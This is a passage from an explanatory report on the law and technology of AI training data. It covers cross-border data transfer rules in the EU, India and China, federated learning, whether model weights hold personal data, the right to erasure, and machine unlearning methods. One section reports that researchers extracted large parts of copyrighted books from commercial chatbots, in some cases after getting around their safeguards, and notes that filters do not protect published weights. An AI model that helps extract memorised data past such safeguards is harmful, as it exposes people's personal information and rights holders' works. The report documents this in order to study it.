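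A newer objection rests on the US Supreme Court's ruling in Trump v. Slaughter on 29 June 2026, which upheld the President's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. EU law requires independent supervision of data protection, and the FTC enforces the promises companies make under the framework. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) counts 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision and concludes that the whole structure has collapsed. The EDPB asked the European Commission in July to review the framework. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the US Commerce Department, replies that the FTC can still enforce companies' commitments. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission says the ruling mainly concerns the framework's commercial side, not government access to data.

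noyb has identified a serious problem, but the framework has not collapsed in law. A Commission decision stays valid until the Commission withdraws it or the Court annuls it. Latombe's appeal may not settle the point either, since the General Court judged US protection as it stood in 2023. In a statement quoted in IAPP's *European General Court dismisses Latombe challenge, upholds EU-US Data Privacy Framework*, that court said the Commission must monitor US law and may suspend or repeal its decision if the law changes. Schrems said in August that his lawyers were drafting a new challenge based on the Slaughter ruling.

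Klingvall also pointed out that the Slaughter ruling doesn't affect other transfer tools, such as standard clauses. A judgment for Latombe on bulk collection would affect them, because an exporter using standard clauses also has to assess US surveillance law. After Schrems II, Meta kept sending European users' data to the United States under standard clauses, and in 2023 the Irish regulator fined it €1.2 billion for doing so. A developer that trains in the United States on European users' chats therefore can't treat the clauses as a complete backup for the framework.

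### India's open default and its exceptions

By contrast, section 16 of India's Act lets a company send personal data to any country unless the government has restricted that destination by notification, as SFLC.in's *DPDP Rules, 2025* explains. The law firm JSA, quoted in Rediff's *India DPDP Rules*, expects this to make transfers faster and cheaper than under the GDPR. A hospital in Pune that has valid consent to share its scans for training could send them to a developer in Texas without checking US surveillance law. The rules on transfers start to apply on 13 May 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force*. They also let the government set requirements for making data available to foreign states.

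Rule 13(4) of India's DPDP Rules, which Mali's *DPDP Rules 2025* (2025) reproduces with a commentary, lets the government require significant data fiduciaries to keep specified categories of personal data in India. These fiduciaries are the large or high-risk processors that the government designates. A committee of officials recommends the categories, and the requirement also covers "the traffic data pertaining to its flow". The rule has no exception for consent or for a contract with the foreign recipient. Mali expects the list to cover categories such as financial, health and biometric data, and puts the maximum fine at ₹150 crore (1.5 billion rupees).

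The rule makes long-term planning difficult for developers, because the government can add a category of data after a developer has built its training process around exporting that data. A chatbot company could send Indian users' health questions to a foreign data centre throughout 2027 and then have to stop. But a smaller company that the government hasn't designated could go on exporting the same kind of data.

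Section 16 leaves stricter laws in place, and the best-known one covers payments. In April 2018 India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, ordered payment companies to store all their payment system data, including full transaction details, only in India. If one side of a payment is abroad, a copy of the foreign part may stay there. The bank clarified in 2019 that companies could process Indian payments abroad if they deleted the data there and brought it back to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever was earlier. That limit is far too short for a training run that lasts weeks. In 2021 the bank barred American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new domestic customers because they had not complied, and it lifted the bans once they did.

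### China's thresholds

In China, operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids, banks and telecoms networks, must store the personal information and "important data" from their Chinese operations inside the country. "Important data" means data that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if someone leaked or tampered with it. Companies that handle personal information on a very large scale must also store it in China.

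The three routes for sending data abroad are a security assessment by the CAC, a standard contract with the recipient, and certification by an approved body. Morgan Lewis' *China's Data Outbound Rules Update* (2025) describes the certification rules as completing this system. The table shows the national thresholds, which are based on the number of people, not records. The count restarts each January.

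| What the company sends abroad in a year | Route |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three |
| Ordinary personal information on 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary personal information on 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
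| Sensitive personal information on 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Important data, or personal information from a critical infrastructure operator | Security assessment |

Some transfers are exempt, such as when a traveller books a foreign hotel. A Chinese company that labels data for foreign clients may also return it without using any of the three routes, as long as it hasn't added Chinese personal information or important data.

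The limit for sensitive information matters most for chat logs. Suppose a company wants to send 500,000 users' conversations to a data centre in Singapore. If the logs held only ordinary information, the company would need just a contract or certification. But if one user in fifty mentions an illness, the logs contain sensitive information on 10,000 people, so the company needs a security assessment. It could remove those conversations first, but filters are poor at recognising health information in ordinary sentences.

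The certification route opened on 1 January 2026, under rules the CAC and the market regulator issued the previous October, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Data Privacy and Cybersecurity 2025 Year in Review* (2026). CMS's *China issues Measures for the Certification of the Cross-Border Transfer* describes certification and the standard contract as alternatives for mid-sized exports. Asia Growth Partners' *Cross-Border PI Transfer Certification* notes that certification is not open to critical infrastructure operators and doesn't cover important data. It therefore gives developers no new way to export the data that China most wants to keep within its borders. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration released list of professional certification bodies* describes the CAC's first list of certifiers, which had three names, including a centre belonging to the CAC's parent body.

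Free-trade zones have looser limits. Freshfields reports that a company in Shanghai's zone needs only a standard contract to send abroad certain ordinary information on 1 to 10 million people, such as data from a shop's loyalty scheme. The zones' lists also cover AI, though Freshfields gives no example of a limit for training data. Outside the zones, regulators have begun to impose fines. In September 2025 they fined a multinational's Shanghai subsidiary for sending customer data to its French headquarters without an approved route or proper consent. They found the violation while investigating a data breach.

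### Which training data the rules affect

Location rules have little effect on text from the open web, because copies of it are already in many countries. The engineer in Lyon put the résumé online, and Common Crawl, a US organisation, copied it. A US developer can download that copy without receiving anything from a company in Europe. In the 2003 Lindqvist case, the Court of Justice held that a Swedish church volunteer had not transferred her colleagues' data abroad merely by publishing a web page about them that people in other countries could open. On that reasoning, the engineer hasn't exported the résumé either. The GDPR may still apply directly to the US developer, but its chapter on transfers does little to stop the download.

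A European developer that assembles the same web corpus in Lyon and rents chips in Texas exports the personal data of everyone in the corpus, so it must rely on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework or standard contractual clauses. The transfer rules therefore burden the European company more than its American competitor, even though both train on the same data in the same state.

The rules matter far more for records that only one organisation holds, such as hospital notes, bank transactions, chatbot logs and telecoms data. Barros (2025) says in *The Case for a Horizontal Federated AI Operating System for Telcos* that telecoms operators hold data such as subscriber identities, call records and location logs, and that most operators can't freely pool such data to train a model, especially across borders.

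One option for a developer that wants to use such records is to train inside the country, if it can get enough chips there. Foreign engineers then can't simply log in to look for errors in the data, because remote access may count as a transfer. Another option is to send a copy of the model to the data, for example by pre-training on web text in one country and fine-tuning on a hospital's records in another. The hospital, or a company it trusts, then holds a copy of the weights, which a developer with a closed model may be unwilling to hand over.

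The third option is to leave the records out, which costs the least and is easiest to defend to a regulator. The model then learns less about people in that country, and a developer can't make up for missing Indian hospital notes by repeating American ones.

### Federated averaging

Federated learning extends the second option to several places at once. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changed model, which a coordinator combines with the others. McMahan and colleagues at Google published the standard method, federated averaging, in 2017. It works as follows:

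1. The coordinator sends the current model, a list of weights w, to each of K sites.
2. Each site k trains its copy on its own n_k records. At every step it lowers the loss on those records a little by changing w to w − η∇L_k(w), where ∇L_k(w) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η sets the size of the step.
3. After many such steps, each site has its own version of the weights, w_k, and sends it to the coordinator.
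4. The coordinator calculates the new model as the average of the local models, weighted by their numbers of records:

w_new = Σ (n_k / n) w_k, where n = n_1 + n_2 + … + n_K

5. The coordinator sends out w_new, and the sites repeat the process until the model stops improving.

Suppose hospitals in Lyon, Pune and Chengdu have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records, and one model weight is 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 respectively after local training. Averaging these values in proportion to record counts gives 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.35. This is closer to Lyon's value than the plain average of 0.50 would be, because Lyon has the most records. If patients in Chengdu differ from those in Lyon, the combined model may work badly in Chengdu, even though its hospital took part.

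McMahan and colleagues let each site take many steps between averages because this needed 10 to 100 times fewer exchanges than averaging after every step. But when sites have very different data, their copies of the model diverge, and the average may not work well for any of them. The exchanges are also large. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so a hundred rounds would send 14 terabytes to each site and 14 terabytes back.

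The best-known cross-border test is EXAM, which Dayan and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2021. Twenty hospitals around the world trained a model without sharing patient data. It used chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory results to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. The researchers measured how well each model ranked patients who would get worse above those who wouldn't, and the shared model scored on average 16% higher than models the hospitals had trained alone.

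EXAM can't show how much accuracy the hospitals lost by not pooling their records, because nobody pooled them. Sheller and colleagues (2020) measured this kind of loss with brain tumour scans from ten institutions, already in one public collection. They trained one model on the whole collection and another by federated learning, treating each institution as a separate site. The federated model reached 99% of the quality of the pooled one. This suggests that federated learning loses little accuracy, at least for images that hospitals produce in similar ways.

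It is much less clear that the loss would be so small for a large language model, because text from Lyon, Pune and Chengdu is in different languages and varies far more than brain scans do. In 2024, Prime Intellect showed that training can be spread across continents at a larger scale, using a related averaging method to train a 10-billion-parameter language model on machines in several countries. But it used public text that could go to any of the machines, so its result doesn't show how much is lost when different records are kept in different places.

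Federated learning also doesn't guarantee that records stay private. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) reconstructed training images and sentences from the updates a site would send. Sites can use secure aggregation, which shows the coordinator only the combined update, or differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide any one person's influence and usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Barros notes that both are still under active research and lack standardised implementations.

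Barros also asks whether the operators, the company that supplies the base model, or the shared software starts and controls the updates. The answer affects who is legally responsible, because in EU law a company can be a controller without ever seeing the data if it helps decide why and how others use it. A coordinator that chooses the model and the training schedule could therefore share responsibility for patients' records that never leave the hospitals.

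### Exporting weights

If the hospital in Chengdu fine-tunes a model on its patients' notes and sends only the finished weights to Lyon, no note crosses the border. But models can memorise text, so someone in Lyon might be able to extract part of a note. Whether the hospital has exported personal data depends on whether the weights count as personal data, and none of the three data protection laws mentions model weights.

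Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, a developer in the EU can't treat a model as anonymous merely because it consists of numbers. It has to show an insignificant likelihood that anyone could obtain training data about a person from the model, whether by analysing the weights or through ordinary queries. Otherwise the weights are personal data, and sending them outside the EU needs an adequacy decision, standard clauses or another ground. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued in July 2024 that language models don't store personal data, which would mean they could be exported without restriction. The EDPB's opinion came later and represents the authorities' common position, so a developer would be unwise to rely on Hamburg's view.

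A September 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice, SRB v EDPS, may also let exporters argue that data which is personal for them is not personal for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. Freshfields expects this to reduce the extra safeguards that some transfers need. The argument works better for coded records than for a language model, because the recipient of coded records may have no list matching codes to names, while a model's user can type in a name and see what comes back.

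Publishing weights online is especially awkward under the standard clauses, because the developer doesn't know who will download them and so has nobody to sign with. The developer could cite the Lindqvist ruling, since publishing weights also only involves putting a file on a website. But that 2003 case concerned a volunteer's home page, and the Court might not be as lenient with a company releasing a model trained on medical records.

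Whether model weights count as personal data matters less in India, where companies may send personal data to any country the government hasn't restricted. It does matter for data the government lists under Rule 13(4), because the rule forbids the transfer of "the personal data" and does not separately cover models trained on it. Because personal data has to relate to an identifiable person, a fraud detector that only scores transactions would probably fall outside the rule, while a chatbot that can recite customers' account details might fall within it. The government could settle the matter by listing models along with the data. The 2018 payments rule raises the same uncertainty, since it covers all data "relating to" payment systems but lists mainly transaction details.

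China exempts anonymised information only if nobody can identify a person from it or restore the original. Model weights that reproduce a patient's note do not meet that condition. Models trained on important data carry a further risk, because GB/T 43697-2024, a recommended standard for grading data, bases the grade of derived data initially on that of the original. A model trained on an electricity grid's records might therefore need a security assessment even if it contained nothing about any individual.

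In practice, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish their weights for anyone to download, and the CAC has not publicly treated this as an export of personal information. That offers the hospital in Chengdu only limited reassurance, because those developers train mostly on web text, while its own model would have learned from confidential notes.

If weights can be personal data, federated learning doesn't avoid the transfer rules, because every round sends new weights across the border. The hospital in Chengdu would need a contract, certification or a security assessment for its updates, depending on how many patients' data they contained. Moving the coordinator to Chengdu would not help, because the hospital in Lyon would then export its updates to China, and the averaged model would still have to leave China for the next round.

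## Whether the right to erasure reaches a trained model

After the engineer in Lyon objects, the developer deletes the résumé from its training corpus. This doesn't change the model it has already trained, because the weights no longer depend on the file. The deletion satisfies the right to erasure unless the weights also contain some of the engineer's personal data. Whether they do depends on how much training text people can extract from a model, and on how easy extraction has to be before the law counts it.

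### How much text people can extract

A memorised passage is extractable if the model reproduces it when someone supplies the text that came before. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, describe the standard test. Researchers take 100 tokens from the training corpus, give the model the first 50 and check whether it generates the other 50 exactly. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct tokens:

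p = P(x₅₁ | x₁, …, x₅₀) × P(x₅₂ | x₁, …, x₅₁) × … × P(x₁₀₀ | x₁, …, x₉₉)

If the model gave each correct token in a passage of about 50 tokens a probability of one in four, the probability p of reproducing the passage exactly would be about 1 in 10³⁰. For p to reach one half, the token probabilities would have to average about 98.6%. An exact match is therefore almost never luck, unless the passage is easily predictable, like a list of the months.

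Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only long passages that matched the book almost word for word. These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Did the researchers have to get around safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
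| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Each figure comes from a single run with settings chosen for that model, so the table isn't a ranking. The book is also an extreme case. Most runs on eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of two of the books.

Repetition explains much of why models memorise some texts more than others. A famous passage appears on many web pages, so a model trains on it many times. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that models generated a sequence that occurred ten times in the training data about a thousand times more often than one that occurred once. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) compared the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 and generally found a higher risk of near-verbatim extraction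 in the larger ones. The models had memorised a good deal of *The Great Gatsby* but very little of *Orlando*, though the largest had memorised more of *Orlando* than the others.

Tests for exact matches also miss some memorised text. For one passage in the Llama study, the probability of the exact continuation was zero, but the probability of a version within five small edits was 86%.

Memorisation of books is a poor guide to how well models memorise a résumé, which may appear in the training data only once. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* gives more direct evidence, from email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in the training data of the open Pythia models. Given the text before each item, the smallest version, with 160 million parameters, completed about 3% of the items exactly. The version with 6.9 billion parameters, still far smaller than commercial models,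 completed about 14%.

These rates probably overstate the danger to the engineer, since somebody who can type the words just before the phone number is likely to have the résumé already. It would be worse if a model gave the number to a stranger who knew only the engineer's name. That is more likely to happen to people whose details appear on many pages, for instance because recruitment sites have copied them.

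### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

The Hamburg data protection authority's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues against applying the right to erasure to a model. In its example, software splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than, say, "he", which would make "Mühe", the German word for effort. The authority considers this information about German, not about anyone called Mia Müller. It contrasts these fragments with the IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers that the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, which serve to identify one device or one car. Denmark's authority had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

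Hamburg concludes that people can request erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs but have no rights over the model itself. It also concludes that a company may use a model lawfully even if the developer trained it unlawfully.

The argument about fragments is too broad, because it also applies to a text file of a novel, which consists of letters that are not individually about anybody. The file is still a copy because software can put the letters back in order. Ahmed and colleagues recovered most of a novel, in order, from three of their four models. They supplied only a short opening passage, so the rest must have come from the weights.

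Hamburg also argues that identifying people from a model would take too much effort. EU law considers only means of identification that are lawful and don't need disproportionate time, money or labour. Hamburg reasons that extracting training data requires expertise, that safeguards may make it illegal, and that nobody can confirm a result without the training corpus. The extraction studies weaken parts of this argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the book when the researchers simply asked, and people can recognise their own phone numbers without the corpus. But the point about effort still holds for many people, because the published rates don't show that a stranger could easily extract a page that occurs once in trillions of tokens.

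### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

Five months after Hamburg, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejected the view that models are always anonymous. The EDPB reasons that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a way that hides the connection. Regulators therefore have to judge each model separately. A model falls outside the right to erasure and the export rules only if the likelihood of extracting personal training data from it is insignificant "for any data subject".

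To decide whether a model is anonymous, a regulator has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from it, given the cost, time and technology available. It also has to consider what would happen if the weights leaked. A model that anyone can download may therefore need harder tests than one that only a company's staff can use. Some models, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous.

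The test is strict because it must be met "for any data subject". A developer might show that its model reveals a phone number in only one case in a million, but the rate could be much higher for a person whose number was on thousands of pages. The developer also has to produce the evidence. The EDPB expects records of tests against known attacks, and notes that passing a test shows resistance only to that attack. If the regulator finds the records unconvincing, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

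This approach fits the extraction evidence better than Hamburg's because extraction rates vary so much between models and texts. Its weakness is that the EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant". A 14% rate is clearly too high, but few developers could say what rate would be low enough. If the test were applied strictly, probably no general-purpose chatbot would count as anonymous, since they can all answer questions about well-known living people.

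The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data*. It treats the prompt as the means of identification and asks, for each application, whether anyone is reasonably likely to use a prompt that identifies a person. The same weights could then be personal data in a public chatbot but not in a program that sorts invoices. This approach is sensible for a company that only uses somebody else's model, but it helps less with the engineer's request, which goes to a developer that offers the model for every purpose.

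Hamburg's view has not become the German position either. In July 2025 the federal regulator, BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on AI models by stating that they can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The legal definition of personal data could still change. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), which summarises a paper by the law professor Douwe Korff, reports that attempts to revive the narrower EU definition have continued since its withdrawal. Such a definition would make it easier to argue that weights fall outside the GDPR.

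### Song lyrics, photographs and the courts

Most court rulings so far on whether a model stores its training data have come in copyright cases. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I ruled for GEMA, a society that manages songwriters' rights, over nine German song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, the judges held that the lyrics were physically fixed in the models and that this was a reproduction under copyright law. ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in response to simple requests, such as one for the chorus of a named song. The judges accepted the match between its answers and the original lyrics as proof of memorisation, without seeing the training corpus.

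OpenAI's defence resembled Hamburg's argument. According to the judgment, published in Bavaria's official database Gesetze Bayern (2025), OpenAI claimed that no identifiable set of numbers embodies any lyric, and that the probability of a particular sequence of words arises only when a user enters a prompt. The law firm Simmons & Simmons largely agrees with OpenAI. Its *Do LLMs actually store data?* (2025) objects to the court's comparison with MP3 files, which are also simplified versions of a work, because an MP3 file always plays the same way while a language model's answers vary.

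A model's weights can contain a text even if its output varies. For a given prompt, the weights always produce the same probabilities. The output varies because software then picks each token using those probabilities. If the weights give each token in the next line of a song a 99% probability, that is enough to say they contain the line, whatever the software picks on a particular day.

GEMA won again on 31 July 2026, when the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered the music generator Suno not to reproduce six works in Germany "by storing parameters or other data structures" in its model without GEMA's consent. Suno trained the model in the United States but ran it on servers in Germany for German users. It can comply by getting GEMA's permission, changing the model or keeping it off those servers. GEMA's testers entered each song's lyrics, title and style but no melody, and the outputs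 contained recognisable versions of the music. They entered one song's prompt 176 times and another's only four times, and GEMA chose the clearest output for the case, so the evidence does not show how often Suno reproduced the songs.

An English judge reached the opposite result on 4 November 2025 in Getty Images' case against Stability AI over an image generator. The judge found that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted by IRIS Merlin, a European legal database) and that its weights are purely the product of patterns learnt in training. The book experiments show that this isn't true of every text in every language model, though it may well be true of most photographs in most image models.

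None of these rulings is final. The OpenAI case was still under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025) reports that the English Court of Appeal is to consider whether a model can be an "infringing copy".

Copyright rulings also don't decide data protection cases, because copyright protects the wording of a text, while data protection covers information about a person in any wording. If a chatbot tells a stranger in its own words that the engineer once had a breakdown, it has disclosed health data without copying any protected text. The Munich judgments matter for erasure mainly because they reject the argument that a model contains something only if somebody can point to the numbers that hold it.

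### Erasure in the EU

Article 17 of the GDPR gives the engineer several grounds for demanding erasure. The most useful one follows a successful objection under Article 21. The developer must also erase the data when it no longer needs them, when a person withdraws consent and no other legal basis applies, or when it used the data unlawfully. It normally has a month to respond, or up to three months for complex requests.

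The exceptions cover freedom of expression and information, legal duties, public health, legal claims, and research that erasure would seriously impair, but not technical difficulty or cost. A developer may be able to rely on Article 11, which suspends the right to erasure if the developer can show that it can't identify the person in its data. It could argue that it doesn't know which weights concern the engineer. But Article 11 stops applying once the person supplies information that makes identification possible, and a prompt that produces the engineer's address might be enough.

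A regulator that finds unlawful training can act without a request. Under Opinion 28/2024, it can fine the developer, temporarily restrict use of the data or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, it can order deletion of the whole dataset or the model. It must weigh the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data and the cost, and may take into account that the developer can retrain instead. European regulators have been cautious about such orders. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, note that the decision was set aside after OpenAI challenged it in court.

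Under the EDPB's approach, whether a developer may keep using a model it trained unlawfully depends on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does, the regulator judges continued use case by case and counts the original breach against the developer in the balancing test. A bank that licenses such a model has to check where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to running it and that the earlier breach doesn't make its later use unlawful, though regulators can still impose penalties for the training. Hamburg would let a company keep using any unlawfully trained model, whereas the EDPB accepts this as a rule only for models that pass its anonymity test.

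### Erasure in India and China

In India, a company must erase personal data when the person withdraws consent or it is reasonable to assume the data no longer serves its purpose, unless another law requires the company to keep it. The company must also make its contractors erase their copies. The right to demand erasure covers only data the company uses with consent or the person volunteered, so the teacher in Pune can't use it against a scraper.

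A chatbot user who agreed to training and then withdraws consent is in a stronger position, but withdrawal does not affect the legality of earlier processing. A developer could argue that it finished training lawfully and may keep the result. The user could answer that the model still contains her data and that storing data is a form of processing. The Act's definition of "data" would help her because it includes any representation of information suitable for automated processing, which describes model weights fairly well.

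China's Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to delete a person's information, without waiting for a request, when they have achieved the purpose or can't achieve it, when they stop providing the service, when the storage period ends, when the person withdraws consent, or when the use was unlawful. If deletion is technically difficult, the company must stop doing anything with the information except storing it and keeping it secure. Read literally, this could be harsher for AI developers than a duty to change the model, because a developer that can't remove someone's information from the weights would have to stop running the model. A provider would no doubt argue that it stops using the information when it blocks it from the chatbot's answers.

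| | EU | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers erasure | Successful objection, withdrawn consent, data no longer needed, unlawful use | Withdrawn consent, a request, or the end of the purpose | End of the purpose, service or storage period; withdrawn consent; unlawful use |
| Exception for technical difficulty | None | None | Storage and security only, until deletion is possible |
| Does the law mention unlearning? | No | No | No |

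China's Interim Measures on generative AI come closest to requiring a change to a model. A provider that discovers illegal content has to stop generating it, remove it and correct the problem through measures "such as model optimisation training". An output that unlawfully reveals someone's personal information could fall under this rule. An April 2023 draft set a three-month deadline for such corrections, but the final version has none.

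### What developers do when someone asks

Developers can delete the record from the corpus and train the next model without it. For a commercial chatbot this may be enough in practice, because companies replace their models quickly. Ahmed and colleagues noticed that Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chatbot by the end of November 2025, nine months after its release. Nine months is still much longer than the GDPR's deadline, and withdrawing a model does not remove weights that other people have downloaded.

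In the meantime, developers block outputs. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to name certain people, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had wrongly described as a convicted criminal. Such a filter also affects everyone else with the same name, and it can block more than the person who asked for help wanted. In April 2024, noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and couldn't block it without blocking everything else about the person.

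Blocking outputs leaves the weights unchanged. Xu and colleagues call this suppression and warn that a chatbot's refusal to answer doesn't show that anything has been removed. The EDPB accepts that output filters may do nothing to prevent direct extraction from the weights. A filter's value therefore depends on who holds the model. Outsiders have to get past the filter if the developer keeps the weights private, as Ahmed and colleagues did with two models, but anyone can run the model without the filter once the weights are published.

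Chatbots also keep copies of personal data outside the weights, in chat logs, search indexes and the stored memory of AI agents. The right to erasure covers these copies like any other record, and the developer can find them with an ordinary search. The developer needs to delete them too, because a chatbot that looks up someone's résumé in an index will still give out the phone number on it, even if no trace of the number remains in the model.

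For the weights, the EDPB suggests that developers voluntarily let people report personal data that a model has memorised, along with the prompt that produces it, so that the developers can reproduce the problem and try to remove the data. To make such a report, the engineer in Lyon would first have to find a prompt that produces the data.

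## Methods for removing data from a trained model

Suppose the engineer in Lyon finds a prompt that makes a chatbot output an old home address, and the developer agrees to remove the address from the model's weights. The records to remove, here the résumé, are called the forget set, and the rest of the training corpus is the retain set. Machine unlearning means changing the model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set.

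### Exact retraining

The surest method is exact retraining, in which the developer deletes the data to be removed (the forget set) and trains again from the same starting point. Training is partly random, for example in the order of the text, so two runs on the same corpus end with different weights. Xu and colleagues therefore call an unlearning method exact if it is as likely to produce any given model as retraining without the forget set would be.

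Retraining a large model from scratch to remove data is expensive. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI launched in 2025, took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million. Even 200,000 chips running nonstop would need 51 days, well over the GDPR's usual one-month deadline. Retraining every month would cost almost $6 billion a year.

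Retraining a model costs less than developing it did, because the developer doesn't have to repeat its experiments. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for roughly 10% of the about $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. Smaller models cost far less to train. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes one that took about 250,000 chip-hours and €500,000, of which fine-tuning and the other final stages used 4,000 hours, or about €8,000. A developer that used someone's chats only in fine-tuning can keep the pre-trained model and repeat just those final stages. This doesn't help the engineer, whose résumé was used in pre-training.

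Exact retraining also removes only the records the developer has found. If a recruitment site's copy of the résumé stays in the corpus, the new model may output the same address.

### Sharded training

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a way to retrain only part of a model. They called it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. It works as follows:

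1. The developer splits the corpus at random into S equal parts, called shards.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange no information during training.
3. When a user asks something, all S models answer, and software combines the answers by a vote or an average.
4. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

One deletion therefore costs 1/S of a full retraining. The saving shrinks with more deletions, because they fall in different shards. A random deletion misses a particular shard with probability 1 − 1/S, and K deletions all miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The average number of shards that K deletions touch is therefore

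S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

Suppose the résumé appears on ten web pages and the developer has 20 shards. The chance that a given shard contains none of the ten copies is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so each shard has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. On average, the developer has to retrain 8 of the 20 models, which together use 40% of the data. For a model that cost as much to train as Grok 4, removing this one résumé would cost nearly $200 million.

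Slicing speeds up retraining a little more. The developer feeds each shard to its model in slices and saves a copy of the model before adding each new slice. After a deletion, the developer retrains from the last copy saved before the model trained on the record. This makes retraining at most 1.5 times faster on average for a single request, and the developer has to store all the copies. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) reports that retraining with 20 shards and 50 slices was 4.63 times faster for 8 deletions from a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs. Sharding alone should give speedups of about 3.0 and 1.7 times by the formula, so slicing probably accounts for the rest.

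Sharding lowers accuracy because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. On simple tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits, Bourtoule and colleagues saw accuracy fall by more than 5 percentage points once they used more than 20 shards. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a single model had the right label among its top five guesses 93% of the time. Sharding cut that by 16 points on average when the models' predictions were combined by voting, and by 12 when they were averaged.

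A chatbot's performance would probably drop more, because language models need so much text, and the developer would have to run 20 models for every answer. SISA suits fine-tuning better. When the researchers started with a model pre-trained on ImageNet and split only the new task's data into ten shards, accuracy fell by about 4 points and top-five accuracy by less than 1 point. A hospital could do the same with its patients' notes, but it could then efficiently delete only those notes, not anything in the pre-training corpus.

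### Gradient ascent and its limit

Approximate methods start from the trained model and adjust its weights with a short run of further training. The simplest is gradient ascent, which is ordinary training in reverse: the algorithm changes the weights so that the loss on the forget set goes up. Developers usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set, a version known as gradient difference, or GradDiff. The algorithm then looks for weights w that minimise

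J(w) = −L_forget(w) + λL_retain(w)

where λ sets how much the retained text counts.

The first term has no lower limit because the loss on a passage can rise indefinitely. If the model already gives the engineer's address a probability of one in a billion, lowering it to one in a trillion still reduces the term. Every such change also affects weights that other text depends on, so a long run can leave a model that writes nonsense.

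Negative preference optimisation (NPO) sets a limit. It compares the probability that the current model gives to a forgotten answer with the probability that the original model gave it. If r is the first divided by the second, the loss to minimise is the average over the forget set of

(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. As r falls towards zero, so does this loss, and the algorithm has almost nothing left to gain. Compared with gradient ascent, NPO multiplies the push on each answer by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). With β = 1, that factor is 1 at the start, 0.18 when the answer has become ten times less likely, and 0.02 when it has become a hundred times less likely. SimNPO is a simplified variant that does without the comparison with the original model.

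NPO also works better with some training on the retain set. In an experiment that Xu and colleagues describe, giving that training more weight at first improved both forgetting and the model's other abilities, but increasing the weight beyond a certain point weakened forgetting.

### Changing what happens inside the model

As a language model reads text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations, which the next layer uses. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on these numbers instead of on the final answer. It minimises

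‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retained text) − h₀(retained text)‖²

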